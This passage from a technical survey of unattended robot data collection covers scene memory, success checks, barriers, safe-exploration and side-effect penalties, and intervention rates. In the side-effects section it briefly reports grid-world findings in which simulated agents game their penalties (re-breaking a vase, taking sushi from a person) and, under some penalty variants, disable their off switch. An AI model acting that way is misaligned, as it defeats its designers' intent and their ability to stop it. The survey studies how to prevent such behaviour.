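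The check covers only position. A tipped-over bottle or a torn towel passes if it is inside the square. A puddle may pass too, and if the VLM treated it as a displaced object, trying to move it towards the centre could spread it. The towel hides whether an object under it is inside the square. These gaps mattered little for the carrot, toy bear, blocks and towel in the main experiments, most of which have no wrong way up. They would matter more on a table with open bottles.

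The VLM is also prompted to ignore anything that isn't on the table. This presumably keeps the robot from reaching for things in the background, but it also excludes a block that has fallen on the floor. The run continues with one fewer object, and the proposer can't be expected to report the loss.

The strict priority could also leave the robot stuck on one task. If the carrot rolls outside the tape and just beyond the arm's reach, the VLM will assign its retrieval in every episode, and the robot will never get to an invented task. A limit of, say, three failed retrievals would solve this, but the software would have to record the failures and have a fallback after the third, such as calling a person or carrying on without the carrot.

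### What RoboClaw remembers

Of the seven systems, RoboClaw has the most elaborate memory. Li and colleagues write it as

$$m_t = (r_t, g_t, w_t).$$

The VLM selects what to do based on the current image and three other inputs, $r_t$, $g_t$ and $w_t$. The first, $r_t$, is the system's current role, such as data collector, and the tools available in that role. The task memory $g_t$ contains the overall task, its subtasks and the progress of each. The working memory $w_t$ contains the skill in use and a history of tool calls, such as starting a policy or requesting a description of the scene.

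This record covers the progress of the task more than the state of the workspace. It can include that the robot has finished putting the primer in the drawer and should now take it out again, which matters for RoboClaw's paired policies. But Li and colleagues don't describe a list of objects or any record of their last known positions or condition.

The log can still contain information that a photograph doesn't. If the robot put the primer in the drawer and then closed it, the current image shows only a closed drawer, but the VLM can infer from the completed subtask that the primer is inside. RoboClaw also writes scene descriptions into its working memory during longer tasks, so an earlier sentence about a fallen bottle might still be there. The software would have to find that sentence and connect it with the right bottle, and nothing in the memory's format ensures that it will.

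Inferences from the log are only as reliable as the verdicts in it. If the primer slipped behind the drawer and the VLM wrongly recorded a success, the task proposer would rely on the log and send the robot to an empty drawer. The robot's failure to find the primer should then cast doubt on the earlier success, but a list of finished subtasks has no obvious way to record that doubt.

### How often proposers choose wrongly

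Fang and colleagues gave five VLMs the same 100 scenes and checked their choices of feasible tasks against human labels. The table shows the expected numbers, based on these results, for a run of 456 episodes, the length of FIND's detailed six-hour run.

| Model | Correct choices | Expected wrong choices in 456 | Time spent choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96% | 18 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 18 | 55 minutes |
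| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 27 | 70 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 32 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 55 | 33 minutes |

These numbers depend on the scenes in a long run being about as hard as the 100 test scenes. The test is also small, so with 96 correct out of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 90% to 98%, which would mean between 7 and 45 wrong choices.

Choosing tasks and judging the results with Kimi K3 would take about 50 seconds per episode, or 6.4 hours for 456 episodes, which is longer than the whole run. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which takes less than seven seconds per episode for both.

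Liang and colleagues labelled all 1,946 attempts in Tether's long run and found that a recent Gemini model for robotics planned correctly 95.2% of the time, which means about 93 wrong plans. The run apparently used an older model that was 94.1% accurate, which would mean about 115 wrong plans, or one every 14 minutes.

Yet people had to step in only five times, so at least 110 of those plans created no problem that a person had to fix. That is unsurprising for six gentle tasks. If the VLM tells the arm to take a toy from an empty shelf, the arm may grasp at air and leave the scene unchanged, but a wrong plan near a full glass could be worse. FIND's list of reasons for intervention also omits wrong task choices, although some of these choices may have led to the dropped and jammed objects that it does include.

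Neither accuracy figure measures how much information the proposer has about the past. Liang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if the robot could carry it out given the current image, and Fang and colleagues also had people label individual scenes. If a toy is hidden behind a bowl, it doesn't appear in the image that both the labeler and the model use. Testing memory would require hiding or damaging objects over a series of episodes, then comparing the model's proposals with a record of what happened.

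### Side effects that a goal check misses

A success check usually tests only whether the robot achieved the goal, so it can miss side effects. The more precisely the question describes the goal, the less of the scene the VLM has to check to answer it. RADAR's questions about the final image have this weakness.

Tether uses a broader definition of success, which requires the robot to reach the goal without disturbing objects unrelated to the task. Liang and colleagues applied this definition when they labelled the attempts, and they also instruct the VLM that judges each attempt to check for it. The VLM compares images from three cameras before and after the attempt, which gives it a better chance of spotting a bowl that has moved behind something else.

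By this stricter standard, 98.4% of the attempts the VLM accepted were real successes, and it recognised 89.6% of all real successes. For a run with about 1,085 successes, that means roughly 16 false successes and 120 missed ones. Liang and colleagues prefer this balance because false successes contaminate the training data, while a missed success only wastes a good recording.

In the earlier bowl-and-cloth example, the bowl slid back by 20 cm during the fourth task. A judge with Tether's instructions would have had good reason to call that attempt a failure. This would have kept a bad example out of the training data, but it would not have shown the proposer that the bowl had moved. The outcome $r_k$ is a single bit, and a 0 could mean that the gripper missed the cloth or that it moved the cloth to the right place but dragged the bowl along. Tether's VLM also writes a short explanation with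 each verdict, which can mention whether other objects moved, but in the published procedure only the yes or no affects the next step. Passing the explanation to the proposer would be an easy improvement to test.

Even a careful comparison covers only one episode. If a toy moves back by 1 cm in each of 15 attempts, each pair of images looks nearly identical, but the toy ends up 15 cm from where it began. Something similar may have happened in Tether's run. The only intervention that didn't involve an overturned bowl was for a toy pineapple that had ended up too far back in the shelf. Liang and colleagues note that the pineapple got pushed back many times, but the robot failed to get it out only this once. They don't say whether it moved gradually or in one push, but a comparison with the start of the run would have shown the change either way.

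### What a fuller scene record would need

To keep track of a scene for a whole night, a proposer would need an inventory of objects, the last known place of each, a reference image, notes on condition, and a rule for when to start a restoring task. The next table shows the closest existing version of each part and whether any of the seven collection systems uses it.

| Part | Closest existing version | Use in the seven collection systems |
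|---|---|---|
| Inventory that persists | MessyMem's record of each object | None |
| Last known places | MessyMem's map, which keeps objects that go out of view | None |
| Reference image | Image from before the attempt in FIND and Tether | Only one episode back |
| Notes on condition | Object properties in MessyMem and CodeGraphVLP | None |
| Trigger for restoring | PlayWorld's tape check | Position only |

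Several of these parts come from research on scene graphs, which are data structures with an entry for each object and links for relations such as "inside" or "on top of". *MessyMem* (2026) describes a scene graph for robots that move around and handle objects. The graph is built from colour and depth images, and it keeps an object's entry after the object leaves the camera's view. After each action, a VLM adds what the action revealed, such as the contents of a container, and whether the action worked. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) stores positions and containment in a similar way. When the robot puts an apple in a box, the software updates the apple's coordinates and its link to the box.

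The recorded locations have to be precise. *GaussMemory* (2026) points out that a note such as "the cup is on the counter" leaves out where on the counter the cup is and what is next to it. Similarly, "the bowl is on the shelf" would be true both before and after the bowl slid out of reach. The useful entry is the distance from the arm's base. The arm can reach 70 cm, and the toy in the bowl went from 64 cm away to 84 cm.

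An object's condition is probably the hardest thing to record. *CodeGraphVLP* (2026), which also keeps a persistent graph, acknowledges that the properties its VLM assigns to objects can change with camera angle and image quality. A glass might therefore be labeled "wet" from one side and "dry" from the other. Some conditions, such as a softened mitt, aren't visible, and the system would have to infer them from use. It could count how often the robot has handled the mitt and compare recent success rates with earlier ones.

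The record also needs to show how the scene changes over time. *LVMem* (2026) lists several graph systems that do this, including Khronos, which models both short-term motion and long-term change, and EGG, which adds entries for events. An event entry could link a crack in a mug to the fall that caused it. *LVMem* also notes that such graphs take work to build and maintain, and in an unattended run the software would have to do that work.

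The task proposer should give older entries less weight. If each episode has a 2% chance of moving an object that is out of sight, the chance that the object is still in its recorded place after 30 episodes is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. At that point, it might be better to spend an episode opening the drawer to look inside than to plan around a guess. None of the seven systems chooses a task just to update its record of the scene.

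False alarms would also add up. Checking six objects after each of 456 episodes takes 2,736 checks. If 1% of them gave false alarms, the robot would start about 27 unnecessary restoring tasks, each of which could knock something over. The software could act only when images from two different cameras show the same problem, but it would then react more slowly to real problems, or miss those that only one camera can see.

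Triggering a retrieval whenever an object is more than 60 cm from the base would leave a 10 cm margin before the arm's limit. But the shelf in the example begins at 55 cm, so the robot would take the bowl down as soon as it had put it there. Triggering at 70 cm would allow the shelf tasks but leave no room for a push. A better rule would depend on the next task as well as the bowl's position. The robot would leave the bowl on the shelf, but move it before putting a cloth in front of it.

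A tabletop robot arguably doesn't need to track the accumulated state of its scene. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (2026) observes that hidden parts of the scene are not a major issue in most tabletop work, but matter much more for a robot that moves through a building. FIND's six-hour run gives this some support, because most of the objects that needed a person's help were probably in plain view. The robot lacked the skill to handle them, and a perfect record of their positions would not have changed that.

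A record of the scene's state could still have made FIND's 30 interventions less disruptive. After the robot failed twice to pick up a mug in an odd pose, the software could have marked the mug as unavailable, continued with the cubes and the drawer, and told a person what needed fixing. It would also have kept the mug in the inventory, so that no one would mistake a night of only opening and closing a drawer for a normal run.

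## Preventing changes the robot cannot undo

If a mug rolls off the table, the robot cannot put it back, even with a complete record of the scene. Designers can keep the mug on the table, for example with a rim, or use software that avoids actions the robot cannot undo. Tether, PlayWorld and AutoEval rely on barriers or limits to the arm's movement. Researchers have studied the software methods mainly in simulation, often in grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves between squares on a small board.

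### Bins, barriers and a piece of string

A bin is a simple way to keep objects within reach. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven arms practise grasping for about 800 robot-hours over four months, which produced the 580,000 attempts mentioned earlier. Each robot's bin held 4 to 10 objects, which staff changed every four hours during working hours. They left the robots unattended at night and on weekends.

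Dropping each object back into the bin was a good enough reset because the robot was learning to grasp objects in any pose. A bottle that landed on its side was another example to learn from. A bin would help much less with hanging mugs or stacking cubes, where a bad landing can make the next task impossible.

Small round objects also rolled into the corners of the bin, where the arm often could not grasp them under any policy because the software kept it away from the walls to prevent collisions. In a separate test, an arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. It succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but only 76% of all 30, so about half of the last ten failed. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute the drop to the last few objects, which were usually very small and often stuck in a corner. During ordinary collection, an object in a corner matters less because the robot can grasp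 something else.

The barriers around the tables in Tether and SOAR involve the same trade-off, since an object that would have fallen to the floor ends up against a wall instead. This is usually an improvement because a later push may free the object, but the robot may still need help.

Some researchers attach objects to the table or the robot. Zhou and colleagues taped AutoEval's drawer and cloth to the table to keep them from falling off. They also stretched thin plastic wrap over one of the sinks so the gripper would not jam in it.

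Mirchandani and colleagues report that tying the oven mitt to the robot with a string made resets vastly more robust, but they don't give a failure rate for the tied mitt. Without the string, the robot lost the mitt or got it stuck about once in 100 attempts, so someone would have had to retrieve or free it about six times in a run of 600 attempts.

A string works well for one object that stays in the open. If the robot had to put the mitt in a drawer and close it, the string could get caught. The string also appears in the camera images, so a policy trained on them might work less well once the string is removed.

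Soft or unbreakable objects reduce the damage from accidents but don't prevent them. A foam block survives a fall but still ends up on the floor. Soft objects can also change with use, as the oven mitt apparently did, so the safest object to drop may not be the best one for a long run.

### Limits on the arm

Other measures restrict the arm. In PlayWorld, Yin and colleagues keep the robot within conservative workspace limits and limit each joint to prevent drastic motions. These limits apply only to the arm, so the team also prompts the VLM to have drifting objects retrieved.

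AutoEval likewise keeps the arm inside a fixed boundary, and it caps the effort at each joint. After roughly 200 hours of operation over two months, its drawer had only light scratches, too faint to show in the images the policy receives. Zhou and colleagues partly credit the effort caps for the consistency of their results over that period.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What can still happen |
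|---|---|---|
| Boundary on the arm's position | Collisions with walls, cameras and other things outside the boundary | The arm pushes a cup across the boundary |
| Limits on joint motion | Sudden swings that throw objects or hit them hard | A series of slow pushes moves a cup out of reach |
| Cap on joint effort | Crushed objects and motors that fail from pressing too hard | A light touch tips over a bottle |
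| Wall or rim | Falls from the table | An object gets stuck against the wall |
| Tape or string | Loss of the attached object | The robot damages that object or loses another one |
| Soft or unbreakable objects | Breakage | Objects fall, jam or lose their shape |

A software boundary can put objects out of reach. Suppose the software keeps the gripper within 60 cm of the arm's base, and the gripper pushes a cup 8 cm wide up to that limit. The centre of the cup is now 64 cm from the base, so the gripper can't pick it up from above without crossing the boundary, even if the arm is long enough.

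One solution is a rim that stops the cup before the arm reaches its limit. A rim 64 cm from the base would hold the centre of this cup at 60 cm, where the gripper could still pick it up. This works along a straight rim, but in a corner one of the gripper's fingers may not fit. Rounded corners or a gentle slope towards the middle would help, though a slope would make stacking harder.

Each of these measures also narrows the tasks that the robot can practise. It cannot learn to carry a drawer that someone has taped down, and an effort cap may prevent it from opening a tight jar. Mirchandani and colleagues first planned to fold laundry, narrowed this to folding one sock, and then switched to hanging the mitt. They finally ran their main real-world experiments on hanging a roll of tape and placing a nut on a peg. Irreversible states were one reason for these changes, along with unreliable success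 detection and the mitt's tendency to deform.

Preventing these changes also makes the recordings less varied. For example, on a table with a rim, the robot can push a cup as far as it will go without losing it. A policy trained on those recordings has no examples of a cup falling off an open edge, and might push too far on a table without a rim.

### Keeping a way back

Software can restrict the robot's actions without enclosing the table. For example, the early abort by Eysenbach and colleagues stops the robot when its next action would make a reset too unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel had already applied a similar idea to whole plans in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They compare it to a beginner flying a model helicopter, who keeps it low enough to land safely if switched off.

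Their method lets a robot explore only if it is likely to be able to return. Let $s_0$ be the home state, $\pi_o$ the policy for exploring and $T$ the moment when someone ends the experiment. The exploring policy is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$P(\text{the robot gets back to } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r) \ge \delta.$$

Here $S_T$ is the state the robot is in at time $T$. The probability covers both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about how the world works.

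The same return policy must work in every version of the world that counts towards this probability. Suppose a ball has rolled behind a box near the edge of a table. The robot can retrieve it from one side but would knock it to the floor from the other, and the robot does not know which side is safe. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it, so pushing the ball there would not be safe at $\delta = 0.9$.

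Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe and unsafe places is not enough, because the risk can depend on how often the robot visits them. For example, pushing a cup past a gap in the rim may be acceptable once but not 200 times in a night.

The level $\delta$ therefore needs to apply to the whole run. For a 90% chance of still being able to recover after 500 episodes, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 4,700. A few hundred attempts would give a poor estimate of such a small risk.

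Finding the best safe policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead estimate the chance of returning cautiously, with a deduction for uncertain moves. The software first finds the best return policy under this estimate, then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the estimate above $\delta$. It repeats both steps whenever the robot learns something new. In their grid worlds, the deduction was about twice as large as it needed to be, so the robot avoided some acceptable moves.

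They tested the method in grid worlds and on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter a crater that it could not leave. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck this way. With $\delta = 0.98$, the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map about 2.4 times as much as it did with the ordinary method over the same 15,000 steps, and with $\delta = 0.70$ about 11 times as much.

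Caution can increase the amount of useful data, because the robot keeps working instead of getting stuck. But the rover learned far more when it could take greater risks, so a robot can also be too cautious. The calculation took about six seconds per move at $\delta = 0.98$, on a map of only 5,000 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, also for a rover exploring an unknown map. However, it assumes that each action has a predictable result, which is often untrue when a gripper bumps a bottle.

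### Relative reachability

A test of whether the robot can restore the original scene treats all irreversible changes alike. Once the robot has broken one glass, it fails the test, so breaking ten more makes no difference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty that depends on how much an action reduces the range of states the robot can still reach.

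They first define how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and an unreachable state has 0. The penalty then compares the actual state $s$ with a baseline $b$, which is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action:

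$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(0,\ R(b;y)-R(s;y)\bigr).$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ possible states $y$. States that become easier to reach count as zero, so they do not offset the losses.

Suppose a bowl can be in the middle of a table, at the edge or on the floor. The robot can move it between the middle and the edge in one step, or push it off the edge in one step, but cannot pick it up from the floor. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the reachabilities are:

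| State to reach | From the middle | From the edge | From the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in the middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bowl at the edge | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bowl on the floor | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the robot pushes the bowl from the middle to the edge, only the middle becomes harder to reach, and the penalty is $(1-0.9)/3$, or about 0.03. If it then pushes the bowl off, it loses access to both the middle and the edge, and the penalty is $(0.9+1)/3$, or about 0.63, which is 19 times as large. With $\gamma_r = 1$, which ignores the number of steps, the penalty would be 0 for the first push and 0.67 for the second.

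This assumes the robot can always bring the bowl back from the edge. If it knocked the bowl to the floor in 20% of attempts, the reachability of the middle from the edge would drop from 0.9 to 0.72, and the penalty for the first push would rise to about 0.09. The formula uses the best possible policy, so a real system would need to use the robot's actual skills instead. Otherwise it would underestimate the danger of leaving a bowl at the edge.

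The penalty can also shrink as a run gets worse. Suppose a mug has the same three possible positions as the bowl, so there are nine combined states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the bowl's fall rules out six of the nine, and the penalty is 0.67. If the mug falls later, that rules out only two of the three remaining states, and the penalty is 0.22. Losing the last usable object could therefore bring the smallest penalty, even though it ends the run. Calculating a separate penalty for each object would avoid this problem.

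### Choosing the baseline

Some baselines let a robot reduce its penalty in unwanted ways. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in grid worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the simulated robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, which would be irreversible. This problem is less likely to matter on a table at night, where the robot causes nearly all the changes.

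Another approach was to compare each state with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. In a test of this approach, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Under some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

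Even this baseline can fail when doing nothing causes damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent driving it is not penalized for spilling coffee inside the car. A robot arm could have the same problem if it held a mug over the floor and its gripper opened when switched off. The baseline would already include a broken mug, so the robot would not be penalized for dropping it.

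Some actions also cause damage later. If the robot sets an orange rolling towards the edge of the table, the orange has not yet fallen when the action ends. The full method therefore predicts what would happen next if the robot stopped, both with and without its last action.

The test closest to a tabletop run had a box in the robot's way. The shorter route pushed the box into a corner from which the robot could not retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushed it to the side. Without a penalty, the robot took the shorter route. It also took that route when the penalty depended only on whether it could restore the baseline exactly, because both routes received the maximum penalty. With a relative reachability penalty, it took the longer route.

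The exact method is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world because the software has to calculate reachability between all pairs of states. Five objects with 100 possible positions each give ten billion states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states. The task-selection rule discussed earlier, which penalizes a task for making other tasks unavailable, simplifies the problem in a similar way. FIND, for example, would have to track only eight tasks.

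### Preserving other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure the loss in terms of goals instead of states in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method gives the robot $m$ additional reward functions, each representing something else it might want to do. As Krakovna and colleagues present it, the penalty is

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\bigl|V_r(b)-V_r(s)\bigr|,$$

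where $V_r(s)$ is the most reward $r$ that the robot could collect from state $s$. On a table, the additional goals might include closing the drawer or putting the toy in the bowl. Pushing the bowl to the floor would make the second goal impossible and so incur a penalty, even if the current task had nothing to do with the bowl.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made simulated robots behave cautiously in grid worlds. This is useful because designers do not have to foresee every object that might matter.

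Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalises the robot for gaining the ability to achieve goals as well as for losing it. A robot that turns an overturned bowl upright can achieve more goals than before, so it receives a penalty for the repair. Counting only losses would fix this, but in one grid world, Krakovna and colleagues found that some versions of the penalty that counted only losses led the robot to disable its off switch, while the versions that also penalised gains did not.

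The weight of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting this weight during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That would suit someone who can accept, say, one lost object per night, if the software could detect each loss.

### Learning which changes are irreversible

Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced reversibility-aware reinforcement learning in 2021. As Xie and colleagues describe it, a classifier learns from the robot's own experience whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If bottles often fall over but almost never return to standing, the classifier marks a fall as hard to reverse. The method does not need to compare every pair of states. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested it in simulation, including on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

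The classifier learns what usually happens, which may differ from what the robot could do. A bottle's fall looks irreversible if the robot has never tried to stand one up. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method covers only a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss repairs that take longer. For example, in an unattended run, a toy put on a shelf might return only after 20 other tasks. The method also applies one threshold to every action, and the designer has to readjust it for each new environment. *Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate of reversibility and adds a way to roll back bad steps. Rolling back is easy in a simulator, but on a real table it would require restoring skills that the robot may lack.

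FIND, Tether, RoboClaw and PlayWorld do not use any of these measures to choose tasks. Unlike a rim, the measures require predicting how each action will change the robot's future options.

### Useful tasks that cannot be undone

The main objection to avoiding irreversible changes is that many useful tasks, such as slicing bread, cracking an egg or watering a plant, require them.

Krakovna and colleagues accept this as an objection to a strict ban, and use an omelette as their example. Their answer is to subtract a penalty from the task's reward instead:

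$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta d.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the penalty and $\beta$ is its weight. A large enough reward can justify breaking eggs to make an omelette. The robot still has a reason not to break a vase on the way, because it can make the omelette without doing so.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose slicing bread has a penalty of 0.3, and knocking over a glass adds 0.4. A rushed slice knocks over the glass and earns a reward of 1, while a careful slice takes longer and earns 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the careful slice is worth 0.6 after the penalty and the rushed one 0.3, so the robot slices carefully. If $\beta$ is below 0.25, it rushes and knocks over the glass. If $\beta$ is above 3, it does not slice bread at all.

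In their grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried up to eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score the robot could not see, which reflected what the designer wanted. On a real table, the same search could mean a lot of broken glasses or nights without useful practice. Self-directed collection also has no natural reward for a slice of bread, so designers would have to estimate how much the practice is worth.

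Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, possibly based on human feedback. An intact mug could have a much higher weight than an intact loaf. Designers could also treat bread as a supply and allow the robot to use ten slices per night before any extra penalty applies. Both solutions require someone to decide in advance which losses are acceptable, which is difficult when a model generates the tasks.

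Pouring also raises the problem of how precisely to describe a scene. If the description includes every drop, even a nearly perfect pour is irreversible, because the robot cannot return all the water to the jug. If it includes only which container holds most of the water, pouring back and forth looks reversible until the jug is nearly empty and the table is wet. A more useful description would include the amount left in the jug and any water on the table. The robot could then keep practising after losing a few drops, but stop before a puddle reached a power strip.

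## How long runs last before a person must step in

A rim or a string makes it less likely that a robot gets stuck, but over several hundred episodes even a small risk has many chances to stop the run. Let $h$ be the chance that an episode leaves the run unable to continue until a person corrects the scene or the robot. If $h$ stays constant and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is

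$$(1-h)^n,$$

and a person has to step in after $1/h$ episodes on average. With $h$ at 1%, the average is 100 episodes, but half of all runs end within 69, because a few very long runs pull the average up.

For an overnight run, it is easier to work in hours. If $m$ is the mean time between interventions, the chance of getting through $T$ hours without one is about $e^{-T/m}$. If nobody comes until the $T$ hours are over, the robot works for an average of

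$$m\,(1-e^{-T/m})$$

hours before it gets stuck or the time runs out.

A robot would need a mean time between interventions of about 76 hours to have a 90% chance of getting through an 8-hour night without one. At 48 seconds per episode, roughly the pace of both FIND and Tether, that is one intervention in about 5,700 episodes.

### The published record

FIND, Tether and AutoEval have the most useful figures, because their papers give both a running time of several hours and a count of interventions. FIND's count comes from the one run, out of five, that Fang and colleagues call representative. Tether's 26 hours were split into four sessions averaging about 6.5 hours, with five interventions in total, so at least one session had two or more. AutoEval ran for 24 hours, but it tested policies on opening and closing a drawer and did not choose its own tasks.

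*Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes a VLA that a humanoid robot used to repeat a logistics task for an hour. It reports a mean time between interventions of 137.4 seconds, or about 26 interventions in the hour.

| System | Running time | Episodes | Interventions | Source of the next task | What counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | 6 hours | 456 | 30 | Software picks from a list of eight | A person must restore the scene before the run can continue |
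| Tether | About 26 hours in four sessions | 1,946 | 5 | Software picks from a list of six | A person corrects a scene that the robot cannot |
| AutoEval | 24 hours | About 850 | 3 | None; it repeats tests of submitted policies | A person helps after automatic recovery fails |
| Habilis-β | 1 hour | About 150 | About 26 | None; it repeats one task cycle | The robot runs out of time, or an operator stops it |
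| PlayWorld | Up to 8 hours at a time, 30 in total | Not given | Not given | A VLM invents tasks | Not defined |
| AutoRT | 7 months, with up to about 20 robots at once | 77,000 | Not given | A language model invents tasks | Not defined |

Neither system that invents its own tasks has a published intervention count. Yin and colleagues say that people occasionally monitor PlayWorld and reset the scene, and that it can collect data for up to eight hours without supervision. Eight hours is presumably the longest run rather than a typical one. Collecting thirty hours of data in sessions of at most eight hours takes at least four sessions, and a robot with Tether's intervention rate would have a 62% chance of completing at least one of four 8-hour sessions without an intervention. Even a run of exactly eight hours with no interventions would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a mean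 of only 2.7 hours between interventions.

The published figures for AutoRT describe staffing. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. Ahn and colleagues required at least one person to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace, so without a barrier someone had to be there even if no robot needed help all day.

The intervention rate shows how much work a person supervising several robots would have. If eight robots each needed help as often as FIND, the person would have to step in every 90 seconds, which is hardly possible to keep up. At Tether's rate, the person would have to step in about every 39 minutes.

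In the longest run without help described in the earlier sections, Gupta and colleagues trained a robot hand for about 60 hours in 2021. By the same 95% standard, this suggests a mean of at least 20 hours between interventions, longer than the average for any system in the table. But the hand had only one object, which it could retrieve after a drop, so the result is weak evidence for how long a robot could work on a crowded tabletop.

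Other long running times include frequent resets. *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 hours of operation for a mobile robot that tidies a household floor. That total covers 104 runs averaging about 14 minutes, and the scene was returned to a common layout before each run. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), one person watched three or four robots practise moving blocks. That person reset a table whenever a block fell off or three to five minutes had passed since the last reset. At that pace, one table would be reset roughly 100 to 160 times in eight hours, whether or not the robot was stuck.

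### The chance of a clean night

The next table applies the formulas to an 8-hour night. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that assume a constant rate, so they include uncertainty from small counts but not differences between nights.

| System | Mean gap | Chance of a clean night | Range for that chance | Average working time before getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | 12 minutes | Practically nil | Practically nil | 12 minutes |
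| Tether | 5.2 hours | 21% | 3% to 61% | 4.1 hours |
| AutoEval | 8 hours | 37% | 5% to 81% | 5.1 hours |

The ranges are wide because three and five are small counts. A system that needs help three times in one day could have a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 times a day. Tether needed help five times in 26 hours, so its true average over that period could be from 1.6 to 11.7 times. The two ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which system would last longer.

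FIND's 30 interventions give a much better estimate of the mean time between interventions, which was between 8 and 18 minutes. FIND clearly needed help more often than Tether, but the difference may be due to the tasks rather than worse software. FIND's robot had to stack cubes and hang a mug, while Tether's moved a soft toy and a bowl.

More hours would narrow the ranges for the other two. AutoEval ran for about 200 hours over two months, but Zhou and colleagues give an intervention count only for the 24-hour run. At the same rate, 200 hours would have brought about 25 interventions, and the estimated chance of a night without one would have been between roughly 23% and 52%. Showing that a robot has a 90% chance of getting through a night without an intervention would take about 230 hours with none.

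### FIND's longest stretch

FIND's longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, four times its mean gap between interventions. A constant rate of interventions would produce a longest stretch of about the same length, so this one is not good evidence that the robot started well and then got into trouble as the scene deteriorated.

Suppose 30 gaps, each with a mean length $m$, all begin at the same moment. With a constant rate, the first of them ends after $m/30$ on average, the next after another $m/29$, and so on, until the last gap runs alone for another $m$. The expected length of the longest gap is therefore

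$$m\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{30}\right)\approx 4m.$$

With a mean gap of 12 minutes, this is 48 minutes, which matches the reported figure. So the longest stretch gives no sign that interventions became more frequent.

The longest gap between interventions, 48 minutes, is only weak evidence that interventions did not become more frequent during the run. With a constant rate, the longest gap would fall between 28 and 76 minutes in nine runs out of ten. If the rate had doubled halfway through, with 10 interventions in the first three hours and 20 in the last three, the expected longest gap would be about 55 minutes, well within that range. Knowing when the 48-minute gap occurred would help, but Fang and colleagues do not report it.

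Damage also had little time to build up during the run, because a person corrected part of the scene every 12 minutes on average. The run shows how FIND performs on a table that gets regular attention. A table that nobody has touched for six hours could be in much worse condition.

### How AutoEval recovers and calls for help

AutoEval tries several automatic remedies before it calls a person. After each trial, it goes through these steps:

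1. A success classifier looks at the final image and decides whether the tested policy completed the task.
2. A separate reset policy tries to return the scene to one of the usual starting states.
3. A reset classifier checks whether this worked. If not, the reset policy runs again.
4. The software also checks the motors and restarts any that have failed. It repeats a trial if a motor failed during it.
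5. If about three resets in a row fail, or the robot reports a problem that it cannot fix, the software sends a message to an on-call person through the workplace chat program Slack.
6. The person corrects the scene or the arm and presses a button to resume.

The reset policy learns from 50 to 100 demonstrations. These start from the scenes left by both successful and failed attempts, because a policy trained only on the scenes left by successes might not be able to handle an eggplant beside the sink. Closing the drawer is simple enough that a fixed program can do the reset. Zhou and colleagues use a reset policy only once it succeeds more than 95% of the time.

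The classifiers are small VLMs, each trained on about 1,000 images. Some can also output "invalid" when an object is out of reach or something else prevents the run from continuing. Zhou and colleagues advise collecting many examples of such scenes because robots can fail in many ways. Setting up a new task takes a person one to three hours.

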